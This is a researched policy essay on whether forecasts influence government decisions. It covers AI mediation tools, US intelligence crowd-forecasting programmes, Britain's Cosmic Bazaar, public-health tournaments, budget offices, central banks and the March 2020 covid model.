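In 2024 experiments by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues on the Habermas Machine, small groups in Britain discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age. Each member privately wrote an opinion. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system treated the predicted rankings as votes and returned the winning draft. Members then criticised this draft, and the system used their criticisms to produce a revised statement in the same way.

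More than 5,000 people took part across the experiments. Participants preferred the system's statements to ones written by human mediators 56% of the time. Members' views also moved closer together after the process. Tessler and colleagues found similar results with a group of about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues later used a related method in a much harder setting. In 2024 they combined AI summaries with repeated rounds of discussion and voting among about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The process produced joint statements that at least 84% of participants on each side supported. However, the peacebuilders had already chosen to look for common ground, and the project had no comparison group to show how much the AI contributed.

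These systems could help a board or an advisory committee see what its members already agree on. The evidence doesn't show that they can settle a dispute over facts, because the Habermas Machine doesn't check whether opinions are true. Participants in the British experiments also didn't have to give anything up, whereas two AI companies negotiating a slowdown would, and each would have reasons to hide its real position.

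### Which questions a minister could ask

Suppose a minister is considering a licensing law for the most capable AI models. The evidence supports using AI tools for some of the minister's questions but not others.

| Question | Does the evidence support relying on an AI tool? |
|---|---|
| Will a named company release a new model by March? | Yes, if the tool has a good record in live tournaments |
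| What could this advisory committee agree to say? | Yes, for a first draft that members can reject |
| When will AI be able to do most researchers' work? | Only as one estimate, which may be too late |
| Would the law reduce serious cyberattacks? | Not yet |
| Which safety research should the ministry fund? | No |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe this century? | No, and no human forecaster has a proven record either |

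The tournaments also don't test how well a tool turns a vague worry into checkable questions, because the organisers write the questions. If the questions don't match the minister's worry well, the tool could forecast them all accurately and still mislead the minister.

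## Why did US intelligence agencies not adopt crowd forecasting?

An accurate tool has no effect if leaders never use it in the work that leads to decisions. During the 2010s, US intelligence agencies ran two large experiments in combining many people's forecasts, one with members of the public and one with their own staff. Almost none of the forecasts reached the reports that policymakers read. Forecasting is a central part of the agencies' work and they had paid for both experiments, so they should have been among the organizations most likely to adopt the method.

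In an earlier attempt in 2003, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planned a market whose prices would forecast stability in the Middle East. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative, the public and Congress recoiled from the idea of "betting on death". DARPA closed the project a day after unveiling it, before it could be tested.

### The ACE tournament

In 2010 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds experimental research for the intelligence agencies, launched a programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). It aimed to find the best way to collect and combine forecasts from many people. In *Superforecasting*, a 2015 public talk, the psychologist Philip Tetlock recalled that senior intelligence officials opposed the project and younger staff pushed it through.

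Five teams from universities and industry recruited thousands of people to answer about 100 questions a year, such as whether Syria's president would still be in power at the end of the following year. Every day, each team sent its probabilities to an independent evaluator, who scored them against what eventually happened.

Daily scoring rewards people for being right early. If a question stays open for 100 days and the event then happens, a forecaster who says 80% throughout gets an average Brier score of 0.04. One who says 50% for 90 days and 95% for the last ten gets about 0.23, which is much worse, even though their final forecast was closer to the truth.

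The teams also competed against a control group, whose forecast was the plain average of its members' probabilities. IARPA's target was to beat that average by more than 50%. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, reports that one team, the Good Judgment Project, beat it by about 70%. After two years, its improvement was greater than that of the other four teams combined.

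Tetlock and his fellow psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project. They gave forecasters a one-hour online class on avoiding common biases, which improved individual accuracy by about 10%. They also found that people forecast better in teams. Finally, they identified superforecasters and gave their answers more weight.

Suppose three people put the chance of a ceasefire at 80%, 50% and 60%. Their simple average is 63%. If the first person's forecast counts three times as much as each of the others because that person has a much better record, the average rises to 70%. Good Judgment's formula might then raise that to 90% if the views of the most accurate forecasters justified it.

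That last step looks odd, but an average can be too cautious when people know different things. Imagine two forecasters who both start at 50%. Each then finds a separate piece of evidence that raises the estimate to 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds:

(7/3) × (7/3) = 49/9, or a probability of about 84%

The average of the two forecasts is still only 70%. But 70% would be right if both people had relied on the same evidence, so a formula needs past results to determine how much to adjust the average.

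Crowd forecasting also needed unusually willing people. It took about an hour a week, and four of the five teams struggled to recruit and keep enough participants. Many of Good Judgment's forecasters spent dozens of hours a week forecasting, for a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards. An intelligence agency could hardly expect busy staff to do the same. AI forecasters remove this difficulty because a program can update hundreds of forecasts every day.

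### A prediction market inside the agencies

Also in 2010, IARPA and the office of the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, launched the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on a classified network. Staff traded in points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. The market drew an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, or about 44 each, so plenty of staff were willing to take part.

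No office took on the market permanently. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes the search for one that would get the forecasts into intelligence reports. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments on behalf of all the agencies, took over the market and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was not their role, because the agency exists to develop new methods. Funding ended in 2020.

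One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports had cited the market in its lifetime, or one or two a year. That count leaves out analysts who changed their minds because of a price but didn't cite it, and the same official said the market's output was hard to cite in the form that reports require. ACE's prediction polls seem to have had even less effect. The agencies circulated Good Judgment's training material, but none of the officials Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to put the polls' forecasts into finished reports.

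### Was the market better than ordinary analysis?

Samotin and colleagues think the crowd forecasting platforms had already proved accurate, so they find the agencies' neglect of them puzzling. That neglect is less puzzling if the prediction market was no more accurate than ordinary analysis.

Stastny and Lehner published the main comparison of the prediction market with intelligence reports in 2018. Intelligence reports usually express uncertainty in words, such as "moderate confidence", so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them directly. Stastny and Lehner posted 99 questions from 41 reports on the market. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports then read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 11.4 percentage points closer to what happened than the analysts' estimates were.

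In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate...*, Mandel (2019) reanalysed the data and disputed this conclusion. The five readers had also given their own forecasts before and after reading each report, and Mandel compared all of these with the market.

| Forecast | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecast before reading the report | 0.194 |
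| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| The same, allowing for events since the report | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecast after reading the report | 0.150 |

The readers, each working alone, did about as well as the market. After reading the reports, they did better than the market, although that difference could be due to chance. This makes it hard to credit the market's result to the wisdom of crowds.

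Mandel also argues that the readers could not keep their own opinions out of their interpretations. The correlation between what they believed and what they thought the reports implied was 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A reader who wrongly expected a coup might read that expectation into a report, and the error would be counted against the report. The readers' average scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so a report could look good or bad depending on who read it.

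The reports were worded so vaguely that, on 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the readers' estimates of what the report implied differed by 50 percentage points or more. This makes the study a poor test of what the reports' authors believed. But it is also a weakness in the reports, because policymakers have to interpret the same words, which are much easier to misread than a market price of 30 cents.

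The market's traders also had the advantage of choosing which questions to answer and when to update, while analysts usually answer what their managers and policymakers ask, by a deadline. Mandel proposed a fairer test in which analysts and the market would answer the same questions, and some analysts would give numerical probabilities from the start. He noted that intelligence agencies rarely allow such tests. In his view, the existing data neither confirm nor rule out a benefit from prediction markets.

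The evidence that Good Judgment beat professional analysts is also thin. *Getting it Righter, Faster* (2017), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, repeated the claim but cited only a paper by the project's own researchers and a radio story. The agencies had good evidence that Good Judgment's methods beat a plain average of forecasts, but much weaker evidence that either system beat their own staff.

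### What officials thought went wrong

Between June 2021 and May 2022, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the platforms. The interviewees ranged from regional analysts to a national security adviser, and half had spent at least 12 years in government. The researchers had drawn five possible explanations from earlier work on technology, risk and bureaucracy, and checked which of them each person's answers supported.

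| Possible explanation | Officials whose answers supported it |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics: analysts had no professional reason to use the forecasts | 15 (60%) |
| Lack of interest: decision-makers did not find probabilities useful | 14 (56%) |
| Perceived efficacy: people did not know how accurate the forecasts were | 12 (48%) |
| Ease of use: the platforms were too difficult or slow to use | 2 (8%) |
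| Transparency: people could not see how the forecasts came about | 2 (8%) |

An interview could count towards several explanations, and each counted towards 1.8 on average. All three researchers classified every interview separately and then discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

Officials who blamed bureaucratic politics said some analysts stood to lose from crowd forecasting. A prediction market gives a junior analyst's trade the same weight as a senior expert's, which threatens people who have built careers on expertise. Numerical forecasts also leave a record of who was wrong. In addition, no agency had the job of introducing new analytical tools across the whole system, and one official said that sharing this responsibility among everyone left no one responsible.

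Some officials thought decision-makers had little use for the numbers. One argued that most major foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. As in the earlier example of releasing a model, that is correct only when the threshold for acting lies outside that range. The objection therefore holds only if real thresholds rarely fall between the analysts' estimate and the crowd's, and interviews can't show how often they do.

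A CNAS case study describes a forecast that interested an official but had little effect. Colombia had stopped spraying coca crops from the air in 2015, and a State Department bureau had to decide how much to spend on destroying them by hand. The bureau worked with Good Judgment, whose superforecasters gave a continuously updated probability that spraying would resume by August 2018. They thought it was unlikely, as the bureau already did.

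The official in charge said a high probability would probably have led the bureau to spend less on manual work or to choose shorter programmes. The bureau could have moved the money, so the forecast could have changed its decision. But the official found it hard to weigh the options even with precise probabilities, because some of the drawbacks were political and nobody had put a value on them. One interview about one decision can't show how often a forecast could change a decision, but it fits the theory that forecasts are most valuable when they contradict what people already believe.

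Other officials had never learned that the forecasts were any good. One said he had not used the platforms as an analyst because he assumed the forecasters were bored staff "who did not have an actual job." Another said that many policymakers found percentages too "squishy" to base decisions on. Better publicity might help, and Tetlock's later book on superforecasting made the methods much better known.

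These percentages are less informative than they look. Samotin and colleagues based them mainly on answers to a question about how to get new forecasting projects past the research stage and make them permanent. People asked that will tend to talk about sponsors, budgets and offices, even if they ignored the forecasts for other reasons. With only 25 interviews, the gap between 15 people and 12 is too small to show which of the top three explanations mattered most. The larger gap between those three and the bottom two is unlikely to be due to chance.

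The 8% figure may understate how much transparency matters. One official said that policymakers struggled to interpret probabilities without the reasoning behind them, but the researchers treated this as lack of interest. Asked separately what should accompany a forecast in a report, most officials wanted to know how the platform had produced it, and several also wanted to know who the forecasters were.

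Samotin and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees were probably not typical of intelligence staff. The researchers found most of them through earlier forecasting projects or academic contacts, and people with those connections may like forecasting more than their colleagues do. All three researchers had published with leaders of the Good Judgment Project. The interviewees could also be wrong about the reasons for the failure, even where many of them agreed. A comparison with a platform that survived longer would help, and Samotin and colleagues suggest studying Britain's.

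They conclude that policymakers' lack of interest was the most basic problem, although bureaucratic politics came up slightly more often. They argue that analysts would have had a reason to use the forecasts if senior people had asked for them. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why senior people did not ask.

### A sponsor, an office or a mandate

The remedy officials proposed most confidently was a senior sponsor, such as an under secretary, who controlled money and staff and insisted on seeing the crowd's forecast. One official thought putting a few forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, the president's intelligence summary, would make other offices want to use the platform. Another thought a few stories of forecasts that had helped senior policymakers would persuade analysts more than any rigorous study of accuracy.

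Relying on a sponsor could work quickly, because it takes only one interested person. But senior officials change jobs, and if the next under secretary has no interest in forecasts, analysts lose their reason to supply them.

A permanent office would last longer. When asked where to house a new platform, ten officials named the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and eight named the National Intelligence Council. Both had already been involved with the prediction market, and neither had kept it going. Samotin and colleagues therefore suggest creating a new office within the Director's organisation whose specific job would be to introduce analytical tools across the agencies.

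The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) may now be a less promising place to introduce a new tool. *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (Intelligence Online, 2026) describes it as losing momentum, with tense relations with the CIA and the White House. The head of its analytical work has gained authority, which might help a new tool inside the ODNI, but other agencies would still have to agree to use it.

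A mandate to address crowd forecasts would not depend on anyone's enthusiasm. Samotin and colleagues asked officials whether analysts should have to mention relevant crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement with them, and 60 percent said yes. Supporters thought the rule would bring disagreements into the open and make it harder for people higher up to pick the analysis they liked. It would also fit existing standards, under which analysts are already supposed to consider alternative explanations and express uncertainty clearly.

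A mandate to cite forecasts could produce citations without changing anyone's thinking. Opponents expected analysts to comply superficially, take the forecasts less seriously because they were compulsory, and eventually turn against the whole platform. An analyst could satisfy the rule by adding one sentence to a finished report. The number of reports citing forecasts would then rise from one or two a year to hundreds, but policymakers might be no better informed.

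A narrower rule could avoid some of this by requiring analysts to respond only when the crowd's probability differs from their own by at least, say, 20 percentage points. They would write fewer explanations, each about a disagreement that could matter. But analysts would first have to give a probability of their own, which many are reluctant to do.

One official wanted the platform's questions to come from the president's security strategy, so that analysts would feel they mattered, and another wanted them to follow the National Security Council's requests. Of the 18 people with a view on secrecy, nine wanted only an unclassified platform, three wanted only a classified one, and six wanted both. An unclassified platform can draw on more people and makes its forecasts easier to share, while a classified one protects secrets and is harder for a hostile government to manipulate.

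AI tools would remove some of these obstacles but not others. A language model can answer a policymaker's own question in minutes and write out its reasons, so an agency would no longer need thousands of volunteers or have to rely on unexplained numbers. But analysts might resent being outperformed by a program even more than they resented a market of their colleagues. The agency would also still need someone to sponsor the program and an office responsible for using it. Samotin and colleagues expected AI tools to face many of the same problems as the crowd platforms.

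### What replaced the early platforms

IARPA kept funding research. Its Hybrid Forecasting Competition tested combinations of human forecasters and computer models, and another programme, FOCUS, studied how well people can judge what would have happened in different circumstances. Both programmes were about improving the methods, which was IARPA's job, and they left open who would use the results.

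In June 2022, crowd forecasting seemed to have a second chance. Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022) reported in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* that the National Intelligence Council had announced a new pilot. They wrote for Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania whose forecasting group had also helped shape the interview study. Open Philanthropy paid for their work.

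Open Philanthropy also gave the first funding to INFER, a public forecasting platform that the University of Maryland and the company Cultivate Labs started in 2022. It grew out of Foretell, an earlier platform at Georgetown University. RAND says that INFER's founders hoped to expand to classified government sites later. The intelligence agencies had followed the opposite order with their own market. Starting in public made recruitment easier but left the platform outside the organisations whose decisions it was meant to inform.

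RAND took over INFER in 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The platform collected 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions that year, according to RAND (2024). In one project, forecasters considered whether China could produce advanced chipmaking equipment despite US export controls, which bears directly on AI policy. RAND's researchers planned to compare the crowd's answers with those of its own analysts and use them in policy proposals. An unnamed part of the US government also commissioned forecasts on security crises around the world.

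These examples show that researchers and at least one government customer wanted the forecasts. RAND's review of the year did not identify a government decision that changed because of one. That isn't surprising for a programme in its first year, especially one whose customers worked on sensitive subjects, but it remains unproven that the forecasts change government decisions, which is the most important step.

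In May 2025, RAND still aimed to build the world's leading crowd-forecasting organisation for policy questions (RAND 2025). That October, Metaculus announced a student forecasting contest with RAND, which planned to talk to selected participants about future roles after the contest ended. RAND has since closed its forecasting initiative. The initiative's archive records 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people over seven seasons, about as many forecasts as the classified market had collected.

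RAND gave no reason in its closing notice. The programme may have lost its funding, or RAND may have found other priorities, so the closure alone doesn't prove that policymakers had no use for it. Still, two US platforms with thousands of forecasters each have closed without becoming a regular part of government analysis.

The closure also affects a prominent plan to revive crowd forecasting. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists memo for the administration that took office in January 2025, urged the Director of National Intelligence to resume work on it, which suggests that the 2022 pilot had not become established. The memo proposed that either RAND's initiative or MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, lead the work.

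The Federation of American Scientists blamed much of the earlier failure on politics inside the agencies. It also criticised IARPA for designing tournament questions that were easy to write and score, even when policymakers had little use for the answers. Under its plan, officials would help write the questions from the start, see forecasts in their regular briefings, and have a simple way to request new ones.

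Helping to write a question might make an official care about the answer, and it would show early if no possible answer could affect the decision. It would also take time that senior officials may not have. The most useful part of the plan may be its proposal to review how forecasts had influenced decisions. The earlier programmes measured accuracy every day but kept no comparable record of influence, so the best available figure for how much the market was used is one person's guess.

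Recent proposals mostly try to fit forecasting into existing work. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents it as a supplement to methods analysts already use, such as scenario planning and exercises in which a team plays the adversary. This could reduce the threat to analysts' status, but they may decide they have no time for an optional supplement. According to the Atlas Institute (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has suggested including market forecasts in all National Intelligence Council reports, which would be closer to a mandate.

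Meanwhile, commercial prediction markets have grown much larger. Americans had staked more than $1.4 billion on the 2026 midterm elections by October, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Betting on Democracy* (2026). Analysts can now look up many market forecasts without their agency building anything. The Preamble's *A Casino for Military Intelligence* reports that a US military intelligence bulletin recommended using Polymarket data in threat assessments.

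Public prices avoid the cost of running a platform, but officials could profit from secret information, and adversaries can watch the same prices for signs of what the United States is about to do. The forecasts may also be least reliable where governments need them most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some of the areas with the most serious consequences.

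## Where have governments acted on forecasts?

Britain made running crowd forecasting part of an office's regular work, which the US agencies never did. In April 2020 the government launched Cosmic Bazaar, an internal website where officials put probabilities on events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for British intelligence analysis, was in charge of the site.

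### Cosmic Bazaar

The platform avoided some of the American problems. According to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), forecasters used only public information, so officials could log in from home or abroad. They were also anonymous, which let a junior data scientist challenge an ambassador. In the first year, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts, though only about 200 took part regularly.

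The best-documented effect concerns Mozambique. In October 2020, when covid was taking up most of the government's attention, forecasters on the site were asked about jihadist activity there. Their answers suggested a higher risk than officials had assumed, and other staff then looked at the country more closely. The forecasters turned out to be right. The Economist also reported that the site's findings were "trickling into" teams working on covid and counter-terrorism, but did not identify anything the government did differently as a result.

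A commenter on *Hypotheses for the global lack of adoption of prediction markets/probabilistic methods* was harsher, calling the site's questions "milquetoast" and irrelevant to decisions. A former intelligence officer noted in Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* that the government kept the results private, so outsiders can't easily settle the matter.

By February 2023 the site had 2,000 forecasters, and its managers agreed to post the same questions as INFER, the American public platform. INFER (2023) said the questions would cover biofuels, AI and the future of the internet, and that the two teams would look for disagreements between the two groups of forecasters. It also said both platforms had already had a positive effect on policy, but gave no example. The joint project was small. When it closed in January 2024, INFER's leading forecasters had each answered at most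 six questions.

In August 2024 the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, invited suppliers of crowd forecasting software to express interest (Cabinet Office, 2024). It wanted an off-the-shelf system for "high priority questions related to analysis and assessment". The notice did not mention Cosmic Bazaar. It shows that some officials still wanted crowd forecasts, though it did not commit anyone to a purchase.

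James Newport, a former Treasury official who now works in forecasting, wrote in 2026 that Britain had closed its internal forecasting market, apparently meaning Cosmic Bazaar. He gave no date, so the closure may have come before the search for a supplier or after it failed. He also gave no reason, though cost, low use or a change of staff could explain it. A permanent owner was evidently not enough to keep the platform going.

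### An account from inside the Treasury

Newport led the Treasury's economic and financial response to the war in Ukraine. He now runs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, which sells forecasting projects and workshops to governments and companies. He thinks forecasters have spent too much effort on accuracy and too little on understanding how officials work.

In his experience, senior officials often don't know which risks to look at. People who build AI forecasting tools, some of them inside government, have also told him that their users wanted help finding the right questions more than a probability.

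One way to turn a vague worry into useful questions is to ask what would be more likely if the worry were justified. Steven Rieber, who oversaw forecasting at IARPA, suggested this approach for questions such as whether China is becoming more aggressive. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that it is. Forecasters put the chance that China seizes a certain island this year at 10% if it is becoming more aggressive and 2% if it is not. If China then seizes the island, the analyst should update to:

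(0.4 × 0.10) ÷ (0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.02) = 0.04 ÷ 0.052, or about 77%

The arithmetic is easy. Somebody still has to notice that the island matters, which is the help Newport says officials want.

Newport also says that advice to a minister passes through senior officials and the minister's private office, and he expects them to send back a raw percentage as too technical. He says he worked with ministers who could not read a graph properly. A forecast could therefore shape the advice without appearing in the final document, so counting citations, as researchers did for the US market, would miss some of its influence.

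According to Newport, the main benefit of probabilities comes earlier, when two people in the same room discover that their estimates are 40 points apart. Both might have agreed that a sanctions package "could" work, with one meaning 30% and the other 70%. They can then ask what each has seen that the other hasn't.

This is one person's account, and his organisation sells the kind of help he recommends. He also complains that funders preferred platforms and research to his training work. Independent sources support some of his account. The American officials in the earlier interview study often said that decision-makers had little use for probabilities. The Institute for Government's *Rapid policy making* (2025), based on a survey of 135 policy officials and 32 interviews, found that pressure for a quick announcement can lead officials to skip the basics of good policymaking. Neither source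 tests his claim about exposing disagreement.

The Swift Centre has studied the barriers to forecasting in government, and Newport says the research mostly confirmed what he already knew. Open Philanthropy's *Swift Centre forecasting workshops* records a $200,000 grant for workshops with British policymakers and a public report on them, which may be the same project. More recently, the centre has tried to fit forecasts to officials' working conditions. Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting's *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes a 2026 contest in which 29 entries turned five AI forecasts into advice for an official with 15 minutes to read and 48 hours to make a recommendation. Advice written within those limits is easier to use, but a contest can't show whether an official would follow it.

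### Trials in Prague and Virginia

Other trials chose the officials first and then the questions. *Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL)* describes a tournament that Czech Priorities, a Prague think tank, ran with Metaculus from October 2022 to March 2023. The think tank developed almost all of the 54 questions with 16 public institutions and ministry departments, so the project had named clients from the beginning. *Forecasting in the Czech public administration* explains that the organisers avoided foreign policy and intelligence partly because they had better links to senior supporters in other ministries.

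Even so, only about a quarter of promising contacts completed the process. The organisers had to do much of the work themselves, and officials often asked about distant events, which might matter for long-term plans but made the forecasts too slow to score. *Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL)* advises others not to expect large, measurable effects. Big decisions draw on so much other evidence and negotiation that nobody can isolate one forecast's contribution, and the traceable effects tend to come from small decisions. The warning is reasonable, but the same difficulty means we can't tell from the trial whether forecasts have large effects that are hard to see or no large effects at all.

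In April 2021 Virginia's health department began a year-long tournament with Metaculus on covid and other public health questions. More than 224 forecasters made 14,937 predictions, according to Metaculus' *Keep Virginia Safe II* (2023). Metaculus chose the questions with the heads of key divisions, and the department used the forecasts in planning sessions and shared them with local health staff and the governor's office. Justin Crow, who coordinated the department's forecasting, said the work had made Virginia "better able to navigate the Delta and Omicron waves".

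A second tournament began in January 2023. Metaculus' *Keep Virginia Safe II Update* (2023) reported that forecasters thought a second flu peak that season was unlikely, which would let officials use resources elsewhere. They also expected the supply of covid vaccines to move to the private market in late summer, so staff could prepare for the change in distribution.

These examples are relevant because a different forecast would have pointed to a different action. But the evidence comes from the supplier and a satisfied client, and neither compared Virginia's decisions with those it would have made using its ordinary epidemic models. The department stopped consulting the forecasts in September 2023, while the tournament was still running.

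### Budgets and interest rates

Forecasts have a much larger and more regular effect on national budgets. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an independent public body created in 2010, publishes economic and budget forecasts twice a year. The chancellor, who runs the Treasury, sets targets for borrowing and debt in future years, and the OBR must say whether the government is on course to meet them. If it isn't, the chancellor has to change taxes or spending, change the target, or admit to missing it.

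In March 2025 a forecast had an unusually clear effect on what the UK government announced. The government's target was to cover day-to-day spending with tax revenue by 2029–30, but the Office for Budget Responsibility's central forecast was a deficit of £4.1 billion if policy stayed the same. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced cuts to welfare and other spending that turned this into a forecast surplus of £9.9 billion.

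The forecast's uncertainty was far larger than the gap she closed. The New Statesman (2025) reports that the OBR's 80% range ran from a surplus of 4% of GDP to a deficit of 4.6%, a spread of nearly £300 billion. That is about 70 times the forecast deficit. Ministers and journalists focused on the central figure anyway. This fits Newport's view that ministers struggle with probabilities, but it also shows they will act on a number when their own rules make it important.

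Acting on the forecast did not necessarily improve the decision. Tax Research UK's blog post *All forecasts are wrong* (2025) argues that cutting services now to meet a target five years away could weaken the economy and make the target harder to hit. MPs forced the government to drop most of its planned disability benefit cuts within months. *Why does the OBR keep making large forecasting errors?* (Castle, Hendry and Martinez, 2026) describes persistent errors in the forecasts of growth, productivity and inflation, and calls for an overhaul of a model that dates from the 1970s. Governments have acted for years on forecasts with a mediocre record and largely ignored crowd forecasts that scored well.

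A 1975 law made the UK Treasury publish two forecasts a year. The chancellor, Denis Healey, fiercely opposed it, but opposition MPs and some of his own party pushed it through, according to OMFIF's *Why restricting the role of forecasters is a bad idea* (2025). Today's legal duty is narrow. It requires forecasts and an independent judgement on the targets, but chancellors write the targets and have replaced them repeatedly. Much of the pressure to heed the forecasts comes from investors. In September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast, the price of government debt fell sharply, and ministers withdrew most of the plan within weeks. Parliament has since made it harder to announce major measures without an OBR assessment.

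The OBR also warns that pensions and benefits are unaffordable in the long run under current policies, but OMFIF says governments have not heeded those warnings. In both cases the forecaster is the same, and the chancellor has the same power to change taxes and spending. But a missed five-year target causes trouble at the next budget, while a chancellor can leave the long-term problem to a successor.

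In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a congressional committee approves. If a bill breaks the budget limits, a senator can object, and overriding the objection usually takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. An unfavourable estimate can therefore force a bill's supporters to find savings or more votes. Supporters can also change how the cost is measured. In 2025 the office estimated that the Republican tax bill would add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. Senate Republicans instead measured it against a baseline that assumed expiring tax cuts would continue, which left most of the cost out of the estimate.

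Central banks, by contrast, rely on forecasts because a change in interest rates can take a year or more to have its full effect on inflation. A bank that looked only at today's inflation would act too late. The Bank of England's rate-setting committee is legally required to aim for the government's 2% inflation target, but not to follow a forecast. It uses one because its decisions require it, and its members vote on rates several times a year whether or not the outlook has changed.

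The committee still has trouble using estimates of uncertainty. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting after inflation rose far more than it had expected. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) recommended dropping the fan charts, which showed the probability of different outcomes as shaded bands, and publishing more alternative scenarios, which show what the Bank might do if, for example, energy prices rose again. Better models would improve forecasts only to a limited extent because, as *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) notes, nobody can predict shocks such as a pandemic.

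### The epidemic model of March 2020

On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published projections from a computer model of how covid would spread through homes, schools and workplaces. They estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain if nobody did anything to stop the virus. A week later the prime minister, Boris Johnson, ordered people to stay at home. Spiked's *The never-ending failures of the forecasters* (2023) calls Ferguson's predictions the "key justification" for lockdown.

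The 510,000 figure was a forecast of what would happen without control measures, a condition Imperial itself called unlikely. Spiked objects that the same kind of modelling predicted 96,000 deaths in Sweden by summer 2020, far more than occurred. But that forecast also assumed no control measures, whereas Sweden restricted some activities and many Swedes stayed at home voluntarily. Sweden's lower death toll therefore doesn't show how many people would have died without these changes.

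The headline death toll can't have caused the change of policy by itself, because the government already had a similar figure. On 27 February its scientific advisers were planning for a worst case in which 80% of people caught the virus and 1% of those died. In a population of about 67 million, that is roughly 536,000 deaths. Ministers ordered a lockdown more than three weeks later.

Imperial's comparison of policies was probably more important, because it undermined the government's existing plan and pointed to a specific alternative. The report projected that isolating the sick and protecting the old would roughly halve the deaths, to about 250,000, but that patients would still need at least eight times as many intensive care beds as the country had. Only much stricter measures would keep demand within capacity.

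Other evidence also supported a change in policy. On 13 March the scientific advisers concluded that delays in the data had hidden many cases and that the epidemic was further ahead than they had thought. Italy had already locked down, which showed that a European democracy could do it. Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, was also pressing for a change. Recchia, a Cambridge researcher, reports that Cummings later claimed that official advice had been badly wrong and that outsiders such as the data scientist Ben Warner had forecast better. Cummings had an interest in saying so, because he was defending his own side of the argument.

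The independent UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on these decisions in November 2025. It judged that the government had done "too little, too late" and called February a lost month. It found that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave, and that earlier, milder restrictions might have made a lockdown unnecessary. Given these findings, the model more likely sped up a change already under way than frightened the government into one it would not otherwise have made. If it sped up that change by even a day or two, the Inquiry's estimate implies that it saved thousands of lives.

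Better forecasts in February might not have helped much without a better way to get them to ministers. Hodgkin and Kelsey (2024), in *Putting analysis and assessment at the heart of government*, report that departments, including the Treasury, shared analysis selectively during the pandemic to support their own positions. Intelligence reaches ministers by a more settled route. The Joint Intelligence Committee can require departments to submit their analysis, its chair has a guaranteed seat at the National Security Council, and the council meets regularly. On domestic policy, ministers often make the real decision outside the formal meeting and at short notice, so analysts may not know when to deliver their work.

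### What the cases have in common

The table compares the cases on four features that might explain why leaders acted. "Decision pending" means someone had to decide soon, with or without the forecast.

| Forecast | Legal duty to respond | Named client | Decision pending | Available action | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmic Bazaar | No | Rarely | Rarely | Varied | Closer attention to Mozambique |
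| Czech tournament | No | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No large measurable effect |
| Virginia tournaments | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Used in planning, effect unmeasured |
| OBR, five-year targets | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Changes to taxes and spending |
| OBR, long-term warnings | No | Yes | No | Yes, but unpopular | Little action |
| US budget estimates | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Changes to bills, or to the counting |
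| Bank of England | No, but a duty to meet the target | Yes | Yes | Yes | Regular use in setting rates |
| Imperial model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably a faster lockdown |

The forecasts with the clearest influence all reached someone who had to decide soon and could do something about the problem. A legal duty isn't essential, since the Bank and the March 2020 government acted without one. The Czech trial and the OBR's long-term warnings show that having a named client isn't enough. Eight cases can't prove that urgency and the power to act caused the influence. Governments may build forecasting into decisions they already consider important, in which case copying the arrangement elsewhere would achieve less.

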